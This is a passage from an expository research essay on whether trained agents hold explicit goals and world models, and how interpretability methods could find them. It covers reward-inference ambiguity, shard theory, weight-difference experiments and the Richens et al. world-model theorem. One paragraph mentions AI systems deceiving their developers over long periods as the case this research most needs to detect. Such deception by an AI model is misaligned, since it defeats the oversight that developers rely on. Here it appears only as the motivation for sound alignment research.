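If a goal has no separate representation, one might hope to infer it from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this is impossible without further assumptions. They split an agent into a reward function R, which scores actions in each state, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy π:

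p(R) = π.

Their subject was human preferences, but the argument applies to any agent. For every policy and every reward function, some planner connects the two. Here are two descriptions of a piece that moves from B1 to D3:

- It wants to reach D3 and chooses the best moves for doing so.
- It wants to avoid D3 and chooses the worst moves for doing so.

Both descriptions predict the same moves in every maze, so watching the piece for longer can't show which is right. We naturally prefer the first, but that preference depends on assuming that the piece's planner is reasonably competent.

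A common way to choose between theories that fit equally well is to prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and a reward function. The second description above is about as short as the first, since it only reverses the sign of the reward and then reverses it again in the planner. Other pairs are probably simpler than any sensible description of a person:

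| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| ignores the reward and always follows π | zero for everything |
| takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else |
| takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else |

Each of these pairs is hardly longer than a description of π itself. No pair that produces π can be much shorter, because the pair is itself a description of π. A realistic account of a person also has to specify which parts of their behaviour come from desires and which from biases, so it needs more information.

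The researchers acknowledge that the argument depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible pair has a one-character name. They argue only that reasonable languages would not favour that pair. They also point out that people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so people must share assumptions that behaviour alone doesn't supply.

Mistakes here could be serious. Suppose an assistant tries to serve a person whose reward function it doesn't know. Its regret is the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward its policy earns. Whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret under some possible reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

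This argument leaves out the evidence available from looking inside a network. The first pair in the table resembles the lookup table in the maze, which has moves but no separate goal, and an inspection could distinguish it from A*. But the ambiguity can return on a smaller scale. If a researcher finds a score of 4 for C1 and 6 for A1, the network could favour either one, depending on how the next step uses the scores. Raising the score for C1 and watching which way the piece goes would show which it favours, so the researcher needs to study the evaluation together with the choice it controls.

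### One objective or many drives

Some alignment researchers doubt that trained systems usually have a single objective. On their view, often called shard theory, training strengthens whatever computations led to reward, which produces a collection of drives that become active in different contexts. The maze network that sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner seems to fit this view, since its choice depended partly on how close the cheese was. If such a network has no overall objective, it is a mistake to ask where it stores one.

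One reply is that planning requires a standard for comparing outcomes. Separate drives may be enough for familiar situations, but deceiving developers over a long period would involve making new plans and checking whether they served a purpose. The systems that matter most for safety might therefore be those with an explicit objective. Proponents tend to hold this view tentatively, because it isn't clear what long-term planning requires.

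Humans are a difficult case for the reply, because they plan well even though no obvious place in the brain holds all their aims. Someone planning to get a banana presumably represents the banana while making the plan. But the banana serves some larger purpose, and a person who lost interest in it might eat something else. An experimenter who found and changed the representation of the banana would change that plan, but perhaps would not change anything lasting.

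The two positions can be combined. A search needs a target each time it runs, but different drives could supply different targets. An experimenter would then find a clear goal in every run, though not always the same one, and the lasting part of the system would be whatever selects the target. The argument from planning gives much more reason to expect an explicit target during a search than to expect one permanent objective behind every search.

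### Comparing weights after a change of reward

If a network does keep an objective in its weights, retraining it on a different reward might show where. One experimenter tried this on a small reinforcement learning agent:

1. Train the agent on reward A until it knows its environment well, and save its weights, W_A.
2. Continue training in the same environment on an unrelated reward B, and save the new weights, W_B.
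3. Look at the difference, Δ = W_B − W_A.

The agent already knows the environment, so its objective should account for most of the change.

This assumes that the agent works out its moves from its goal and its knowledge. In A*, changing the goal from D3 to A3 alters one coordinate. In a lookup table of shortest routes, at least four of the eight entries the two versions share must change (those for B1, C1, B3 and C3), and none of them is the objective. Training on B may also improve the agent's knowledge of places that hardly mattered under A, or lead it to store old knowledge more efficiently. Δ mixes all these changes together.

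The experimenter tested the idea by subtracting the change Δ from the original weights W_A. If adding Δ made the agent seek what B rewarded, subtracting Δ might make the agent avoid it. Since the subtraction would also harm the agent's general ability, the experimenter briefly retrained the agent on A. The retrained agent showed no visible tendency to avoid what B rewarded.

The failure isn't very surprising, because a network's behaviour needn't be proportional to its weights. Suppose the pull towards B's goal is the square of some weight, and training raises the weight from 1 to 2, so the pull goes from 1 to 4. Subtracting the same change from the original weight gives 0, which removes the pull, but no weight could make the pull negative.

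The experimenter suggested retraining copies of the agent on many unrelated rewards and averaging the changes, so that irrelevant ones would cancel out. But a plain average could cancel the changes to the goal and keep the irrelevant ones. Suppose that training to go left changes a goal weight by −1 and training to go right changes it by +1, while both improve the agent's map and raise another weight by 0.5. The average change is 0 for the goal weight and 0.5 for the map weight. Looking for weights whose changes vary a lot between rewards, but very little between repeated runs on the same reward, might work better. If the agent stored individual moves, though, this method would still pick out the weights that store them.

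Some agents might also have an objective that retraining doesn't change. For example, an agent could aim at whatever its reward signal currently favours, and so contain only a pointer to something in its environment. A new reward would change the agent's behaviour but not the pointer.

### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

The same problem arises for knowledge. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that anyone who can give a sufficiently capable agent goals and watch its choices can work out how the agent's environment behaves. They compare this with planning, which derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and with goal inference, which derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Their method derives the world model from a policy and its goals.

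In this paper, a world model is an estimate of P, the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. The proof depends on several assumptions.

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other.
- The agent sees the full state, receives its goal as an input, and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.
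- Goals can consist of up to n subgoals in sequence, and can offer alternatives ("do this or that").
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The theorem places no conditions on the agent's architecture or training. It also avoids the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found, because the experimenter sets the goals and the proof assumes that the agent pursues them competently.

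The method uses either-or goals. Suppose a door opens on 70% of attempts, and the experimenter wants to recover that number. The agent has to try the door ten times, but first it must press a blue or a red button. If it presses blue, it succeeds if the door opens at most *k* times. If it presses red, it succeeds if the door opens more than *k* times. The agent can't influence the door, so it can only pick the more likely outcome.

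| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* openings | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | red |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | red |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | blue |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | blue |

An optimal agent switches from red to blue at *k* = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10. A less reliable agent with δ = 0.5 need only choose an option at least half as good as the best one, so it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, giving an estimate from 0.6 to 0.8. More attempts give a finer estimate but require a more capable agent, because they make the goal deeper (ten attempts make a goal of depth 21). Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state recovers the entire world model.

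Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an event with a true probability of 0.5, this gives the following limits:

| Depth of goals (n) | Failure rate δ = 0.1 | Failure rate δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

An agent that can handle very long goals must therefore encode an accurate model, even if its failure rate is high. Rare events are an exception. If P = 0.01, the error limit for n = 50 and δ = 0.1 is 0.02, twice the probability, so such an agent could treat the event as impossible.

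The researchers also tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely on some goals at every depth tested, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence. The average error was still low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. These results are encouraging, but they come from a very small environment.

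The theorem doesn't apply to agents that consider only the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that we can't usefully bound the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if those choices are perfect. If it goes left to reach some state in one step, we learn only that left is at least as likely to work as right. The chances could be 2% and 1%, or 99% and 98%. Goals with many steps reveal more because the experimenter can adjust the number of successes a goal requires until the agent's choice changes.

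*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments the agent only partly observes and to agents that act partly at random. The new proof also applies to less general agents, since its goals combine only two different subgoals.

### Recoverable but not stored

Richens and colleagues prove that a capable agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent contains an explicit map or uses one to plan.

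The maze's 90-entry lookup table shows the difference. Its route from B1 to B3 is left, down, down, right. If B2 were open, the piece could have gone down twice instead. Since the table gives shortest routes, we can infer that B2 is a wall, and we could find the other wall in the same way. But no entry describes a wall. The information is spread across the entries, and the person querying the table combines it.

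A table could pass the either-or test. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 50 attempts for each, and 50 values of *k*, the table needs to store only 100,000 first moves from a given starting state, at one bit each. It needs another 400 entries, one for each pair of states, so that the agent can keep returning to the state where it makes its attempts. For any one combination, the row of 50 first moves switches from red to blue at about 50 × P, so the table contains the probability only as the position of that switch. By Kirsh's test the probability is implicit, because finding the switch takes longer as the row grows.

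A table like this would be useless for other goals, and an agent that handles a very wide range of them probably needs something more compact. We used the same compression argument as a reason to expect search, and it has the same weakness here, since it makes a reusable model plausible without showing what form the model takes.

An agent can also plan well without settling on a model of the world. In one proposal, the agent starts with a rough plan and repeatedly draws a few possible worlds at random, checks how well each fits its observations, and adjusts the plan to suit each world, with larger adjustments for better fits. It discards those worlds before drawing new ones. Suppose the plan is a single number and there are two kinds of world. The best plan is 10 in the first kind, which has a weight of 0.8, and 0 in the second, which has a weight of 0.2. If the adjustments reduce the squared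 error, the plan settles at about 8. The plan reflects the evidence about both kinds of world, but the agent never stores a best guess about which one it is in. A researcher who examined the agent at any given moment might find only a possible world that it was about to discard.

This agent would need more computation than one that keeps its model, so training may be unlikely to produce it. The example still shows that an agent can plan competently without a lasting model that a probe could find.

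A related difficulty affects the good regulator theorem of 1970, which is often taken to mean that any agent that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues, who refer to a discussion by Wentworth, point out that the theorem shows only that the agent's policy is deterministic, under strong assumptions. A policy that takes the same action in every state would meet this condition, but nobody could use it to predict anything.

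The new method can also miss knowledge. An agent might have an accurate map but plan so badly that it fails most goals. Its choices would then provide little evidence about the map, though a probe might still find it. Using both probes and questions about behaviour is worthwhile because they lead to different errors.

### Finding what a snapshot misses

Testing the network on varied inputs is the simplest way to deal with lazy representations, but choosing those inputs at random is inefficient. Inputs are more useful when rival explanations predict different results, as with the chess programs after an exchange of queens. It also helps to vary the goal while keeping the situation the same. The either-or questions recover a probability that no single answer contains, and moving the goal from D3 to B3 makes A* use its knowledge of the left side of the maze. The experimenter still has to guess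 which circumstances matter.

Reading the weights reduces the need to guess, because the weights contain a rule even when the current input doesn't activate it. Taufeeque and colleagues contrast their work with studies that trace a language model's computation on particular prompts. Those explanations hold only for the prompts studied, whereas an explanation based on weights should apply to every input. In practice, it applies only as far as researchers understand the weights. Even the small Sokoban network has channels that nobody has explained, and language models are far larger.

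Intervening on a network's activations can create situations that no input would. Ordinary Sokoban levels never start with two half-built routes in the network's memory, but writing them in made it possible to distinguish a preference for short routes from a preference for the first route to connect. An experimenter could likewise activate the features for some rare circumstance and see whether a new goal appears. However, artificial activations can also cause behaviour that would never occur naturally, so this evidence is stronger when the weights or a natural input point to the same goal.

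If researchers studied the network alone, they would miss some tendencies even if they used all these methods. For example, if a chess program brings out its queen only because good opponents force it to, neither its weights nor its activations contain that goal, so researchers would have to have the program play to find the tendency.
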